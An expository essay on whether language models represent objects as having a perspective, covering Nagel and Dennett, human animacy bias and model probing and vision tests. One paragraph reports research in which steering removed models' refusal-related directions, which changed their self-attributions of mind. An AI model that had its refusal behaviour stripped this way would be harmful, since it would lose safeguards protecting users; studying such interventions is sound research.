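# Do Language Models Treat Objects as Having a Perspective?

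## What it would mean for an object to have a perspective

A perspective is a standpoint from which someone, or perhaps something, sees, knows or feels. People readily attribute one to other people and to most animals. They mostly don't attribute one to objects, but there are exceptions. Drivers, for example, plead with cars that won't start. Language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, learn from enormous quantities of human writing, and the distinction between things that have a point of view and things that don't appears throughout that writing. Do the models learn this distinction? If they do, how do they classify chairs, cameras, robots and oceans, and do they show the same tendencies as people? There is a fair amount of evidence on these questions, much of it indirect.

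The phrases "the woman facing the window" and "the chair facing the window" have the same grammar, and both the woman and the chair have a front that points at the window. But a reader infers more from the phrase about the woman. She can probably see the street and will know if a car pulls up. She may be hoping the car is her sister's, and the wait may feel long to her. Nobody infers any of this about the chair, even though the word "facing" doesn't rule it out. The difference must come from what the reader already takes women and chairs to be.

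### Four senses of perspective

The chair does share a spatial viewpoint with the woman, meaning a location and a facing direction. A person can be right or wrong about what is in front of the chair or to its left. This only requires the chair to have a front, not to see. A football on the same carpet has a location but no front, so nothing is to the football's own left.

A thing's access to information depends on what reaches it where it is. The woman at the window has access to the street. If she shuts her eyes, she keeps her viewpoint but loses most of that access. People rely heavily on access when they work out what others know. In *True Believers*, Daniel Dennett (1981) notes that we treat exposure to a fact as normally sufficient for knowing it. We don't believe someone who says "I didn't know the gun was loaded" if they stood by, awake and sighted, while it was being loaded.

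A belief is how someone takes things to be. It is an attitude, like wanting, fearing and hoping. Suppose a woman puts milk in the fridge at eight and leaves for work, and her son finishes it at ten. At noon she has no access to the fridge, but she still believes, wrongly, that there is milk in it. We treat belief separately from access because a belief can be false, while access can only be missing or incomplete.

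Having a perspective can also mean having felt experience, and the usual definition of that comes from another philosopher, Thomas Nagel. In *What Is It Like to Be a Bat?*, Nagel (1974) argued that an organism has conscious mental states if and only if there is something it is like to be that organism, "something it is like for the organism". The phrase means how things are for the subject, not what the experience resembles. Nagel chose bats because hardly anyone doubts that they, as mammals, have experience, yet they navigate by a form of sonar unlike any human sense. A person can imagine hanging upside down in an attic and catching insects in the mouth, but that only gives what it would be like for a person to behave as a bat does.

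Nagel holds that every such fact belongs to a particular point of view, by which he means a type of view that sufficiently similar creatures can share, not a spot in a room. A "point of view" in this sense has very little to do with "facing the window", so a study of one is not automatically evidence about the other.

### How little it takes to count as a believer

Dennett is far more generous to objects than Nagel, at least about belief. He describes three ways of predicting what a thing will do. From the physical stance, we reason from the thing's material and the forces acting on it, as a cook does when predicting what will happen to a pot on a hot burner. From the design stance, we assume that the thing will work as designed, which is how most people know when their alarm clock will ring without knowing what is inside it. From the intentional stance, we treat the thing as a rational agent,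 work out which beliefs and desires it ought to have given its situation and purpose, and predict that it will act on them. Dennett holds that if we can predict a system's behaviour this way reliably and over a wide range, the system is a believer in the fullest sense of the word.

Dennett tries predicting behaviour from beliefs and desires with clams, chess programs and apple trees. For areas with late storms, he advises planting varieties that are "cautious" about concluding that spring has come. He also tries it with lightning, which an electrician once described to him as wanting the best way to ground, and with the lectern in the lecture room. If the lectern believes that it stands at the centre of the civilised world and desires above all to remain there, it will stay put, and it does. Dennett rejects this case because everyone already knew that the lectern would do nothing, and anyone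 could choose a belief and a desire to fit. The strategy adds no predictive power for the lectern, or for an ordinary chair.

The thermostat is a harder case. It turns on the boiler when it senses that the room is too cold, and a householder who knows nothing about switches can predict this by supposing that it "wants" the room warmer. Dennett grants it perhaps half a dozen beliefs but then denies that they have much content. The device has no concept of heat or of a boiler, since the same mechanism with different attachments could regulate the water in a tank or the speed of a train. Its states come to be about heat, and about this room, only as one adds more ways of sensing (an eye for shivering occupants, an ear for their complaints) and more things it can do.

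*Comments on Dennett from a Cautious Ally* contains an objection that goes further, which it calls a unity condition. Describing an animal as wanting and thinking is useful because the animal seeks food in many different ways, in response to different sensory inputs, and no single chemical or physiological explanation covers just those cases. With a simple thermostat, one mechanism explains every time it switches on or off, so attributing a belief and a desire to it unifies nothing that the mechanism doesn't already unify. This seems right about the thermostat, but it has much less force against a robot that gets to its charging station by a different route each day.

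In his 1981 essay, Dennett holds that whether the intentional stance succeeds is an objective matter, and that to be a believer is just to be something the stance reliably works on. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models*, a review by Freire, Nahon and colleagues (2026), describes the stance as a pragmatic strategy without any metaphysical implication. That is true of adopting the stance, which anyone may do with anything, but it leaves out Dennett's claims about what the stance's success means.

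Nagel's argument implies that a machine's passing Dennett's test, even with ease, would not show that it feels anything. We could ascribe intentional states to robots that behaved like people but experienced nothing, so experience cannot be analyzed in terms of those states. Nagel concedes in a footnote that such robots may be impossible, but he thinks nobody could discover this by examining the concept of experience. We can therefore at least conceive of a robot that has beliefs but no felt experience.

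### Animacy, agency and mind

Few studies of language models measure perspective itself. More measure animacy, agency or mind, which tend to occur with perspective and are easy to mistake for it.

*Where Animacy Lives in Large Language Models* (2026) defines animacy as whether an entity is "alive, sentient, or capable of intentional action". Meeting any one of these criteria is enough, so a plant counts as animate because it is alive, and a robot might count because it can act intentionally, even though it is not alive.

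People also treat animacy as a matter of degree. *Embedding derived animacy rankings offer insights into the sources of grammatical animacy* (Li, 2025) reviews a study in which 126 English-speaking students rated 72 nouns on a 100-point scale. Dogs, giraffes, babies and mothers averaged above 95, while teachers, princes and queens averaged around 90, roughly level with worms, spiders and flies. Linguists who compare languages find a different ranking in grammar, with the speaker first, followed by the person addressed, third persons, kin, other humans, other animates and finally inanimate things. English grammar also shows traces of animacy, such as the preference for "John's book" over "the book of John". The grammatical ranking seems closer to perspective because it starts with the speaker, whereas the students rated living, moving creatures highest. A model that has learned one of these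 rankings need not have learned the other.

Agency has at least two definitions, and the one engineers use is less demanding than the one psychologists use. *Agentic Large Language Models*, a textbook by van Duijn, van der Meer and colleagues (2026), counts anything as an agent if it performs actions, observes the effects and uses the feedback to adapt how it acts. A vacuum-cleaning robot that learns the layout of a flat qualifies, but a plain thermostat falls just short because it acts and senses without ever changing its rule. For psychologists who study mind perception, the process by which people attribute mental capacities to things, agency covers planning, self-control, communication and moral action. They distinguish it from experience, which covers pain, pleasure, hunger and consciousness.

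Mind is the broadest of these notions because anything that believes, wants or feels has one. Anthropomorphism is the attribution of a humanlike mind to something that is not human. Freire and colleagues distinguish it from animism, the attribution of life or spirit, because a person can believe that a river is alive without believing that it has a human psychology.

Fiction separates these properties more clearly than life does. The narrator of Willem Jan Otten's Dutch novel *Specht en zoon* is a painting, which cannot move by itself and never communicates with the people around it. It spends its early days in the artist's studio with its front against a cold wall, yet it finds out that he paints only people. *The language of an inanimate narrator* (Trompenaars, Hogeweg and colleagues, 2018) compared the painting's language with that of a human narrator in another novel by Otten. The human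 narrator appeared mostly with verbs of action, the painting mostly with verbs of thinking and sensing. The painting has a great deal of perspective and almost no agency, yet readers accept it as a character. Readers can accept even a peanut as a character. In an experiment cited in the paper, five sentences of a story about a peanut were enough to make "in love" easier for readers to process than "salted".

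The table applies all the criteria to some hard cases. Mind has no column because a "yes" under belief or felt experience already means that the thing has a mind. The belief column uses Dennett's test, and several cells are open to dispute.

| Case | Spatial viewpoint | Access to information | Belief or attitude | Felt experience | Animacy | Agency |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chair | Yes, it has a front | None | None | None | Inanimate | None |
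| Camera | Yes, through the lens | Records what is in view | None to speak of | None | Inanimate | None |
| Thermostat | A location, no real front | One quantity, the temperature | Barely, and disputed | None | Inanimate | Switches a boiler by a fixed rule |
| Plant | A location, seldom a front | Light, warmth, season | Only as a handy way of predicting it | Widely doubted | Alive, but rooted to the spot | Growth and flowering, no planning |
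| Doll | Yes, it has a face | None | Only in play | Only in play | Inanimate, human in shape | Only in play |
| Robot | Yes, through its sensors | Yes, often a lot | Yes, if its behaviour is rich enough | Open | Not alive, but it moves | Yes, if it adapts to feedback |
| Peanut in a story | If the story gives it one | Whatever it witnesses | Yes, in the story | Yes, in the story | Animate in the story | As the story allows |

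No two columns sort the cases the same way. The camera is inanimate, but it has a viewpoint and takes in information. The plant is alive and has hardly any viewpoint. A model that tracked only animacy would therefore rank the plant above the camera, while one that tracked access to information would probably do the reverse. A woman and a chair differ in every column except spatial viewpoint, so an experiment that compares only women with chairs cannot show which difference the model responds to.

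### What there is to measure in a language model

A language model predicts the next token, a chunk of text that may be a word or part of one. *Understanding Large Language Models* (Keller and Eisenmann, 2026) gives the example of "unhappiness", which a common scheme splits into "un", "h" and "appiness". After "the woman facing the window saw a", the model assigns a probability to every token in its vocabulary. Presumably, words like "man" and "car" get a good deal of the probability and "of" gets almost none.

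These probabilities yield a measure of how unexpected a word was, its surprisal:

surprisal(word) = −log₂ P(word | the words before it)

Suppose that after "the peanut was" a model gives "salted" a probability of 1/4 and "amused" a probability of 1/1024. The surprisals are 2 bits and 10 bits. If a story about a cheerful peanut comes first and the surprisal of "amused" drops to 3 bits, the story has changed the model's predictions about peanuts. Surprisal can be measured on any text without asking the model questions, which is useful for a subject on which its answers may be unreliable.

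To turn text into probabilities, the model computes a vector, or long list of numbers, for each token at each layer. These vectors are its activations. Keller and Eisenmann describe how the vector for "bat" may start out with features of both the animal and the sports equipment, then lose the animal features if "baseball" appeared earlier in the text.

A direction is a line through the space of activations along which some property varies. Li built one for animacy in two older models, BERT and GPT-2. At each layer she averaged the vectors of animal words and the vectors of object words and subtracted the one average from the other:

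a = mean(animal words) − mean(object words)

The animacy score of any word with vector e is then its projection onto that line, e · a / ‖a‖. In BERT, animals scored above humans and humans above objects at every layer. The order was the same in GPT-2 at every layer except the last, though the gap between animals and humans was not always statistically significant. This matches human raters' order but differs from the order in grammars.

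A probe is a simple classifier that researchers train to read a property off a model's activations. *All Quiet on the Neural Front* (2026) reports that a probe trained to tell sentences about pain from control sentences in one grammatical person could also do so in the other, with an AUC of 0.93 to 1.00 (0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect). The paper also reports a direction in the activations that represents pain. Relative to controls, first-person pain lay further along this direction than third-person pain at every layer but one in a Llama model and at 62 of 64 layers in the largest Qwen model tested. So the activations carried something about whose pain it was, as well as the fact that the text was about pain.

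Two cautions apply to every probe. First, as Freire and colleagues point out, a model may not use the information that a researcher can decode from it. Second, a probe may succeed because of simple word associations. *World Properties without World Models* (2026) reruns tests that other researchers had reported for a "pain axis" in 25 language models, this time on static word vectors, which give each word one fixed list of numbers regardless of the sentence it appears in. If averaged static vectors pass a test, a language model's passing it may show only that pain words tend to occur with other pain words.

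Steering tests more directly whether the model uses a direction. The researcher adds or removes the direction in the model's activations as it runs and observes the output. For example, one could push "chair" along the animacy direction and see whether the next word becomes "sighed" more often than "creaked".

The last distinction is between base models and instruction-tuned models. A base model has learned only to predict text, so if it is given "Does a chair have a point of view?", it may well continue with a second quiz question. An instruction-tuned model, which has had further training to follow requests and observe safety rules, will answer the question.

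### Having, lacking, and nothing either way

The answer will very likely be "no". What would that establish?

In an example from Dennett, a person who does not believe there is milk in the fridge may simply have no opinion about it. Similarly, a person who has never wondered whether the office stapler has a point of view does not believe that it lacks one. A model processing "the chair facing the window" might represent the chair as having a perspective, as it presumably does with the woman. It might instead represent the chair as lacking one, in which case something in the activations marks the chair as a thing that does not see or know and keeps the model from predicting that it will notice the car outside. Or the activations might contain nothing on the matter, and the model never starts to form a prediction about noticing.

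The second and third cases can produce exactly the same text, and a low score on an animacy direction doesn't distinguish them either. Li's method gives a score to any word, including "Tuesday", and it would be odd to conclude from that score that the model represents Tuesday as lacking a viewpoint. To tell whether a model represents an object as lacking a perspective or doesn't represent the matter at all, a researcher would have to find the representation of that lack and intervene on it.

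A plain "no" is even weaker evidence of how the model treated the object while reading, because the question itself raises the matter. A model with nothing in its activations about a chair's perspective while reading a story can still answer when asked, using the general knowledge that chairs are furniture and furniture has no mind. People often answer this way about things they have never considered. A yes-or-no question also has no option for "no opinion", so a model without one can end up answering "no".

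Training may also explain why a tuned model says that a chair has no perspective. *Theory of Mind and Self-Attributions of Mentality are Dissociable in LLMs* (2026) reports that safety training reduced models' tendency to attribute minds to non-human animals and to spiritual beings and forces. When the researchers used steering to remove the directions associated with refusing unsafe requests, the models again attributed mental states to themselves significantly more, but their scores on tests of reasoning about other people's minds did not improve. Extending these findings to chairs is a guess, because results about animals and spirits may not apply to furniture, and few people would expect even an untuned model to say that a chair has a perspective.

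A model's silence is no better evidence than its denial. The models in *All Quiet on the Neural Front* did not report the pain states that the researchers had injected into them, although the pain direction carried information at every layer about whose pain a sentence described. Asking a base model whether a chair has a point of view would at least avoid the safety training. But its "no" would only be a likely next word in text where someone asks that question, and such text is rare outside jokes and philosophy classes.

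## Animacy bias in people, and the same tests given to models

The term "animacy bias" can refer to two different tendencies. People favour animate things, noticing them faster than objects in photographs and remembering words for them better than words for objects. People also over-attribute, so when asked what happened in a short film of moving triangles, they describe goals and feelings that the shapes don't have. Psychologists don't often ask people directly whether an object, such as a chair, has a point of view.

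Someone could easily have one tendency without the other. For example, a person who sees only triangles in the film might still spot a pigeon in a photograph faster than they would spot a coffee mug.

### Noticing and remembering living things

The best-known evidence on noticing comes from *Category-specific attention for animals reflects ancestral priorities, not expertise* (New, Cosmides and Tooby, 2007), which tested adults on a change-detection task. Viewers saw a photograph of a natural scene for a quarter of a second, then a blank screen, then the same photograph with one object missing, then another blank. This sequence repeated until they found the difference, which was hard to spot because the blank hid the moment of change. People detected changes to animals faster and more accurately than changes to any kind of inanimate object in the study. They missed 34% of the inanimate changes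 but only 11% of the changes to animals or people. According to *Visual Attention*, a page from the authors' own research centre, the Center for Evolutionary Psychology, viewers noticed an elephant 100% of the time, a red minivan 72% and a mug 67%.

The minivan was included to test whether practice or danger produced the effect. *Early Attention to Animacy*, a study of 11-month-olds, explains that city dwellers have far more practice with vehicles than with elephants, and that vehicles are more likely to hurt them. If either explanation were right, people should have been good at spotting vehicles, but they weren't. New and colleagues concluded that humans evolved a system for keeping watch on animals.

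In that design, though, the animals and objects appeared in different photographs, so the animals may have stood where changes are easier to see. *The Change Detection Advantage for Animals* (Hagen and Laeng, 2016) tested this with artificial scenes of 18 to 20 animals and objects on a grassy plain. One group of people found missing animals faster than missing objects, in 3.18 seconds on average against 3.40. A second group saw the same scenes, but with each animal that would vanish replaced by a matching object, and each object that would vanish replaced by a matching animal. This group found the missing objects faster, in 3.07 seconds against 3.35. Both groups were therefore faster at the same locations, whether those held animals or objects.

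Hagen and Laeng had expected to strengthen the original finding, so they went back to the original photographs. They replaced a dog in a back street with a pram and a fish under water with an anchor, and the advantage again moved to the objects. When they instead turned the photographs upside down and blurred them to make the contents hard to recognise, the animal photographs kept their advantage. That is hard to explain if the advantage depended on recognising an animal.

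The evidence on memory is stronger. In two studies that James Nairne and colleagues reported in *Adaptive Memory* (2013), people recalled more animate words from a list, such as "baby", "soldier" and "duck", than inanimate ones, such as "doll", "purse" and "hat". The researchers had matched the words for how meaningful they were and how easy they were to picture. *Exploring word memorability* compared 20 properties of 1,638 words with how often 147 people recalled them, and animacy had the strongest correlation with recall.

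The cause is less clear. Nairne's animate words included "python" and "spider", which may be more exciting to read than "slipper" and "rake". According to *Encoding Effort Eliminates the Animacy Advantage in Memory*, the advantage survives many changes of procedure, but nobody has identified a single main cause. It disappeared when the experimenters manipulated people's effort by making some words more valuable to remember than others. The advantage also depends on the kind of memory test. In *A direct replication and extension of Popp and Serra (2016, experiment 1)*, people recalled animal names better than object names without prompts, but worse when given a cue for each name.

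Gelin (2019) describes how people remembered an invented word better after reading something like "JODE enjoys cooking" than after reading that JODE is made of wood. Since the word has no animacy of its own, the memory effect must depend partly on how people think about a thing. But *Remembering the Living*, a review, adds that people also remember an object better if an animate thing has touched it. Presumably nobody thinks that a cup acquires a mind when someone picks it up, so better memory for a thing is poor evidence that people grant it a point of view.

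### How animate is a fly?

Gelin defines animates as living things that can move by self-propulsion. By this definition, a fly is as animate as a teacher. The students in the rating study that Li reviewed rated the two about equally, though they rated giraffes higher. If they had been rating how humanlike a thing's mind is, they should have rated the teacher well above the giraffe. It is unclear why they didn't, but perhaps "teacher" makes people think of a job, while "giraffe" makes them think of a large body walking around.

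Memory researchers also treat animacy as a matter of degree. *Exploring animacy as a mnemonic dimension* (VanArsdall, 2016) combined word norms with recall tests, which lets researchers test whether small increases in animacy go with small increases in recall.

Attention seems to follow a different gradient, on which the fly ranks much lower. In a visual search experiment in *Animate monitoring is not uniform*, people were quicker to find mammals than other animals, but they were not significantly quicker to find those other animals than inanimate objects. All the animals, but none of the objects, could move by themselves. The paper suggests that people were responding to features such as fur and four limbs, but warns against drawing strong conclusions from one experiment.

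When a language model's animacy scores follow the same order as the students', as BERT's did in Li's work, the match is weak evidence about perspective. The ratings put a fly level with a teacher, so they can hardly measure how much each of them knows or feels.

### Goals and feelings in moving shapes

In a 1944 film by Fritz Heider and Marianne Simmel, a large triangle, a small triangle and a small circle move around the screen, and at one point the circle opens a door and goes into a room. *Explanation in Artificial Intelligence* (2017), a review of how people explain behaviour, reports that viewers who described the film gave the shapes intentions, emotions and personality traits. Freire and colleagues mention pursuit, conflict, fear and escape.

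Those descriptions come much closer to attributing a perspective than reacting faster to an elephant does. A viewer who says that the circle is hiding from the large triangle implies, perhaps without noticing, that the circle knows the triangle is there and expects it not to find the circle in the room, which is a belief about the triangle's beliefs. Saying that the circle is afraid implies that it feels something.

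*Dark, Beyond Deep* (2020), a review of research on vision and common sense, points out that the original film doesn't show whether the movement or the sizes and shapes produced the effect. Even when still, a large triangle next to a small circle looks a bit like a bully. Later researchers got similar results with moving letters, which suggests that movement produces much of the effect.

Seeing goals in moving shapes can be correct. Ying, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Grounding Social Perception in Intuitive Physics*, made 500 animations in the style of Heider and Simmel, each with two trapezoids, some circles and a landmark in every corner. A planning program moved the trapezoids. It gave each one a goal, such as taking a circle to a landmark or keeping the other trapezoid away from one, along with a strength and a limited field of view. The circles moved only when a trapezoid pushed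 or carried them.

The researchers had set the trapezoids' goals, so they could check people's answers. The 200 participants identified the right goal 78% of the time, and correctly judged whether the trapezoids were friendly, hostile or neutral 89% of the time. They also agreed closely with one another. These trapezoids probably qualify as simple believers by Dennett's test, since treating them as having goals predicts where they will go. Viewers over-attribute when they conclude that a trapezoid is also frustrated, or when they see a goal in shapes that drift at random.

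Favouring and over-attribution lead to different predictions about objects. In a story where a cat is asleep on an armchair, readers who favour animate things will pay more attention to the cat, and if they forget one of the two, it will probably be the chair. They still classify the chair as an object. If the chair is a little nearer to the door every morning, readers who over-attribute will start to think that it wants to leave, and so will no longer classify it as a mere object. The JODE result suggests that the chair would then also become easier to remember.

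A language model could likewise have either tendency alone. If it favoured animate things, it might predict words about the cat more accurately than those about the chair. If it over-attributed, it would give "wanted" too high a probability after "the chair" in a text that gave no reason to expect that word.

### When people anthropomorphise

In 2007, the psychologists Nicholas Epley, Adam Waytz and John Cacioppo proposed three factors to explain why people see minds in some things more than others, and more at some times than at others.

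One factor is what people already know, termed elicited agent knowledge. People know more about being human than about being anything else, so they use that knowledge to reason about unfamiliar things, especially things that look or move like a person. They may correct this first impression if they know better and have time to think. Another factor is the wish to understand and predict events, or effectance motivation. For example, people are more likely to say a car has a temper if it starts only on some mornings than if it starts every morning. The last factor is the wish for company, or sociality motivation. People who lack human contact should be more likely to treat a pet or a gadget as a companion.

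Only the knowledge factor has an obvious counterpart in a language model, which has learned from a vast amount of text by and about people. There is no evident reason to think that a model gets lonely or that an unreliable car frustrates it. But lonely and frustrated people wrote some of its training text, so a model could learn to predict the word "stubborn" after a description of an unreliable car without having the motives that led people to write it.

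The account also suggests a way to check whether a model's anthropomorphism works like the human kind. One could describe the same machine as reliable in one text and erratic in another, and see whether the model uses more words about mental states when the machine is described as erratic. Even if people and models showed similar results, the causes might differ.

### What models report seeing in the triangles

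The tests of favouring don't transfer easily to models. People find it hard to detect changes between two pictures because a blank screen interrupts their attention, but a model receives both pictures whole. The memory test relies on people forgetting words, and a language model can usually copy out a list that is in its prompt. *Where Animacy Lives in Large Language Models* cites the work of New and Nairne as background but looks for animacy in a model's internal computations instead of repeating their experiments. The film of the triangles is easier to adapt, at least for vision-language models, which take images as well as text.

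Zhang, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *Cross-Task Dissociation in Frontier Vision-Language Model Theory of Mind*, used the Frith-Happé animations, silent clips of about twenty seconds that descend from Heider and Simmel's film. In some, one triangle persuades, mocks or deceives another. In others, one chases or follows the other, and in the rest both drift at random. People tend to describe the persuading and mocking with words like "coaxing".

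The researchers tested nine models, including GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.7 and Gemini 3.5 Flash, on twelve clips. They showed each clip as a single image of sixteen frames, numbered in order in a four-by-four grid, and asked the model to describe what happens. Other language models then scored the descriptions on a scale that psychologists had used with people. Each description got one score from 0 to 5 for how much intention it attributes to the triangles, and another from 0 to 3 for how well it fits what the clip was meant to show.

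On the clips about persuading, mocking and deceiving, the models averaged 2.31 for intention and 0.94 for fit. The published averages for typically developing adults are 4.3 and 1.7, and those for a group of autistic adults are 2.9 and 0.5. If each pair of scores is a point on a plane, the distance from the models to the typically developing adults is

√((4.3 − 2.31)² + (1.7 − 0.94)²) ≈ 2.13

and the distance to the autistic adults is 0.73. Zhang and colleagues stress that these are distances between averages and don't diagnose anything. All nine models scored below typically developing adults on both scales. The highest intention score was 3.08, for Gemini 3.5 Flash, and the lowest was 1.0, for Grok 4.3.

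So the models attributed less intention to the triangles than people do, which is the opposite of over-attribution. Their average scores were closer to those of typically developing adults for the clips with chasing or random drifting, which suggests that their descriptions weren't worse for every kind of clip.

Some of this comes from the still images. When the researchers numbered the frames, five of the nine models attributed the most intention to the clips about persuading and mocking, less to the chases and the least to the random drifting. Without the numbers, none of the models did, so those five had apparently had trouble working out that the grid showed a sequence in time.

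The researchers also tested four of the models with the frames in reverse order and, separately, with only one frame from the middle of each clip. Reversing the frames barely changed the average intention score on the mental clips, which went from 2.65 to 2.56. This would be surprising if the models were following a story, because coaxing someone out of a box looks quite different backwards. With a single frame, the score was still 1.96, so the models could evidently get a good part of their answer from the triangles' appearance and positions.

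The single frame had the opposite effect on the random clips, raising the intention score from 0.98 to 1.48. Without the other frames to show that the triangles were only drifting, the models attributed more intention to them. This is the closest the study comes to finding over-attribution, but the rise is small and comes from a single run of four models on four clips, so it might well not be repeated in another run.

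However, a grid is a poor substitute for a film, and the human averages come from people who watched the triangles move. When the researchers gave Gemini 2.5 Pro three clips both as video and as grids, its scores were similar, with 85.8% agreement on their measure. The scoring adds some uncertainty, because the judging models correctly scored fourteen examples from the original human studies, but no person scored the nine models' descriptions. A model given sixteen numbered diagrams may also describe them literally because people who ask about diagrams usually want a literal description.

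Ying and colleagues found a similar gap between models and people in their trapezoid study, though they asked a different question. They had Gemini 2.5 Pro, now an older model, identify each trapezoid's goal and the relation between the two trapezoids. It did worse than people, and its answers correlated with theirs at less than 0.6. It had particular trouble when the trapezoids were competing. Two trapezoids pulling one circle in opposite directions can look a lot like two carrying it together, unless the viewer thinks about the forces.

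The researchers' own program, SIMPLE, does think about the forces, in a manner of speaking. It guesses the trapezoids' goals, relation and strengths, simulates how they would then move, and compares the simulated path with the one in the film:

P(guess | path) ∝ P(path | guess) × P(guess)

A guess is more probable if its simulated path stays close to the real one. The program's judgments correlated with people's at 0.82 for goals and 0.78 for relations. A version without the physics, which used only simple descriptions of what was near what, often failed to identify the goals even when the trapezoids had no relationship to each other.

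The task assumes that the trapezoids have goals, so Gemini's poor score here is not evidence that it under-attributes goals to shapes. A model could readily attribute goals to shapes and still pick the wrong ones. The Frith-Happé clips test more directly whether a model treats a shape as having a mind, because the model can describe them without mentioning goals.

The shortfall extends beyond geometric shapes to cartoon characters. *Brain-Aligned Multimodal LLMs for Social and Emotional Understanding of Cartoon Movies* (2026) compared three models' ratings of animated films with people's. The average correlation was 0.434 for how positive or negative the emotion was, but 0.265 for mentalising, which concerns what goes on in the characters' minds. For one model on one film, the mentalising correlation was slightly below zero. The models agreed with one another more than with people. However,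 these correlations measure only whether the models' ratings rose and fell at the same moments as people's, so a model could attribute too much mind overall and still get the same correlation.

### Whether a reach has a goal

The animated triangles are used to test whether a model attributes a mind to a shape. In 1998, Amanda Woodward devised an experiment for infants that tests whether an observer expects different things of a person and an object after both have made the same movement.

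A baby watches a hand reach for one of two toys, and then the toys change places. The baby should expect the hand to follow the toy if it thinks the toy was the goal, or to return to the same place if it noticed only the direction of the movement. Infants expected the hand to follow the toy, but they didn't expect this of an inanimate object that made the movement.

Treger and Ullman (2025), in *Concepts Learned Visually by Infants Can Contribute to Visual Learning and Understanding*, made a version of the test for adults and vision-language models. In one set of videos, a figure such as a girl or a dog goes to one of two objects, and the objects then swap places. The viewer chooses which of two pictures comes next, one with the figure going to the same object and one with it going to the same place. In the other set, a pendulum hits something like a ball and pushes it towards one of the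 objects. Treger and Ullman counted "same object" as the right answer for the figure and "same place" for the ball.

Two hundred adults each saw one video, and eight models saw all 200 videos as series of still frames. Guessing would give 50%. The table's last column, calculated from the other two, shows how many percentage points more often each viewer chose "same place" for an inanimate mover than for an animate one.

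| Viewer | Animate mover: chose same object | Inanimate mover: chose same place | Difference in "same place" answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adults | 75% | 81% | 56 |
| Qwen 3.5 Plus | 85% | 88% | 73 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 63% | 90% | 53 |
| GPT-5.2 | 84% | 58% | 42 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 37% | 94% | 31 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 53% | 50% | 3 |
| Qwen VL Max | 48% | 49% | −3 |
| GPT-4o | 35% | 60% | −5 |
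| Gemini 3.1 Flash | 41% | 47% | −12 |

Treger and Ullman emphasise the low scores with animate movers, which ranged from 35% to 53% for five models. The same models could tell the animate figures from the inanimate ones almost perfectly, and the average accuracy across all eight models was 98%. The researchers conclude that the models recognised that a girl is animate but did not infer that she would go after the thing she wanted. They contrast this with infants, whose performance they put at about 75%. That comparison is loose because the infant figure is based on looking behaviour, while the models made an explicit choice between two pictures.

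The newer models look somewhat better in the last column. Claude Opus 4.6 scored only 37% with animate movers, but it strongly tended to choose "same place" for every mover. It chose that answer for 94% of the inanimate movers and 63% of the animate ones, so it did treat the girl differently from the ball, though not differently enough to get her right most of the time. In each of the four model families, one model clearly distinguished animate from inanimate movers, while the other hardly did, or did so slightly in the wrong direction. Qwen 3.5 Plus made the sharpest distinction of any model, and a sharper one than the adults.

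Even that doesn't show that Qwen treats girls as having goals and balls as lacking them, because the girl moved by herself while the ball was hit by a pendulum. A model could answer correctly about the ball by reasoning that the pendulum will hit it again in the same direction, without any general view about whether balls have goals. Separating the two explanations would require a video of a girl being pushed or a ball moving by itself. The use of still frames, at most ten per video, probably matters less here than with the triangles, since a viewer only has to see what the girl or ball ended up next to.

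Treger and Ullman also trained two networks to predict where an actor would go next, to test whether an early concept of animacy helps with this task. The networks differed only in that one also received a label for each actor, "animate" or "non-animate". The labels had no meaning to the network before training. With 320 training examples, the network with labels reached perfect accuracy, while the one without them stayed at about 80%. When the researchers later introduced new actors in a longer version of the task, the network with labels scored 100% and the other scored 65%.

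This result is less surprising given that the label determines which rule the actor follows in these examples. Animate actors always went to the same object and inanimate ones always went to the same place. In a harder version, both networks had to work out the categories from two extra frames at the start, which showed whether the actor could move by itself. One network learned to sort actors by this before it learned to predict their behavior. It again did almost perfectly, while the network that learned everything at once reached 85% with its largest set of examples. A network can therefore benefit from having a category of self-moving things, but it may not form a usable one by itself from a small amount of data. Large commercial models were trained on far more data, so the result may not apply to them.

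Self-movement can also lead people to mistake an object for an agent. In an experiment by Yuyan Luo and Renée Baillargeon that Treger and Ullman describe, five-month-old infants saw a box start moving across a table on its own. When the box then went to one of two objects, the infants expected it to go to that object again, as if it had a preference. The eight vision-language models saw only animate figures that moved by themselves and inanimate ones that a pendulum pushed. Their scores therefore show whether they treat a girl as an agent, but not whether they would make the same mistake about a self-moving box.

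## Spatial viewpoint: what an object faces

An object can have a spatial viewpoint without moving as the infants' box did. A chair has one because it has a front, so people can say what is in front of it, behind it and on either side. Such descriptions are easy to misunderstand because the speaker may be using the chair's orientation, their own or someone else's.

### Three frames of reference

Suppose a photographer is looking at a chair that faces her. A ball lies beside the chair, on her left, and a friend stands further to the left, looking across the ball towards the chair. The photographer can say that the ball is to the left of the chair. It is also correct to say that the ball is on the chair's right, because someone sitting in the chair would have it on their right. For the friend, the ball is in front of the chair, because it lies between him and the chair.

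Descriptions like these each rely on a set of directions, called a frame of reference. *Do Vision-Language Models Represent Space and How?* (Lee, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) distinguishes three frames that speakers often confuse. The photographer uses an egocentric frame when she describes the scene from her own position, and an addressee-centred frame when she describes it from the position of the friend she is talking to. An intrinsic frame is based on the chair's own front.

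A facing direction is enough to work out left and right in each frame. On a floor plan where x runs to the photographer's right and y runs away from her, anything that faces in the direction (a, b) has its right side in the direction (b, −a). If d is the ball's position minus the chair's, then

side = d · (b, −a)

is positive when the ball is on the right and negative when it is on the left. Here d = (−1, 0). The photographer faces (0, 1), which gives −1, or left. The chair faces (0, −1), which gives +1, or right. The friend faces (1, 0), which gives 0, so for him the ball is on neither side. The chair's direction goes into the formula in the same way as the photographer's, and it makes no difference that only one of them can see.

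A ball has no front, so a speaker who describes something as "in front of the ball" has to assign it one, presumably without thinking that the ball sees anything. English speakers usually treat the ball as if it faced them, which makes the near side its front, but they keep their own left and right. Hausa speakers tend to treat it as facing the same way they do, so its front is the far side. Tamil speakers treat the ball as if it were a person facing them, so the near side is its front and its left and right are the reverse of their own.

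### When people leave their own viewpoint

People can use a frame of reference other than their own when asked. It is harder to find out whether they do so unprompted, and whether they do so only for things with minds.

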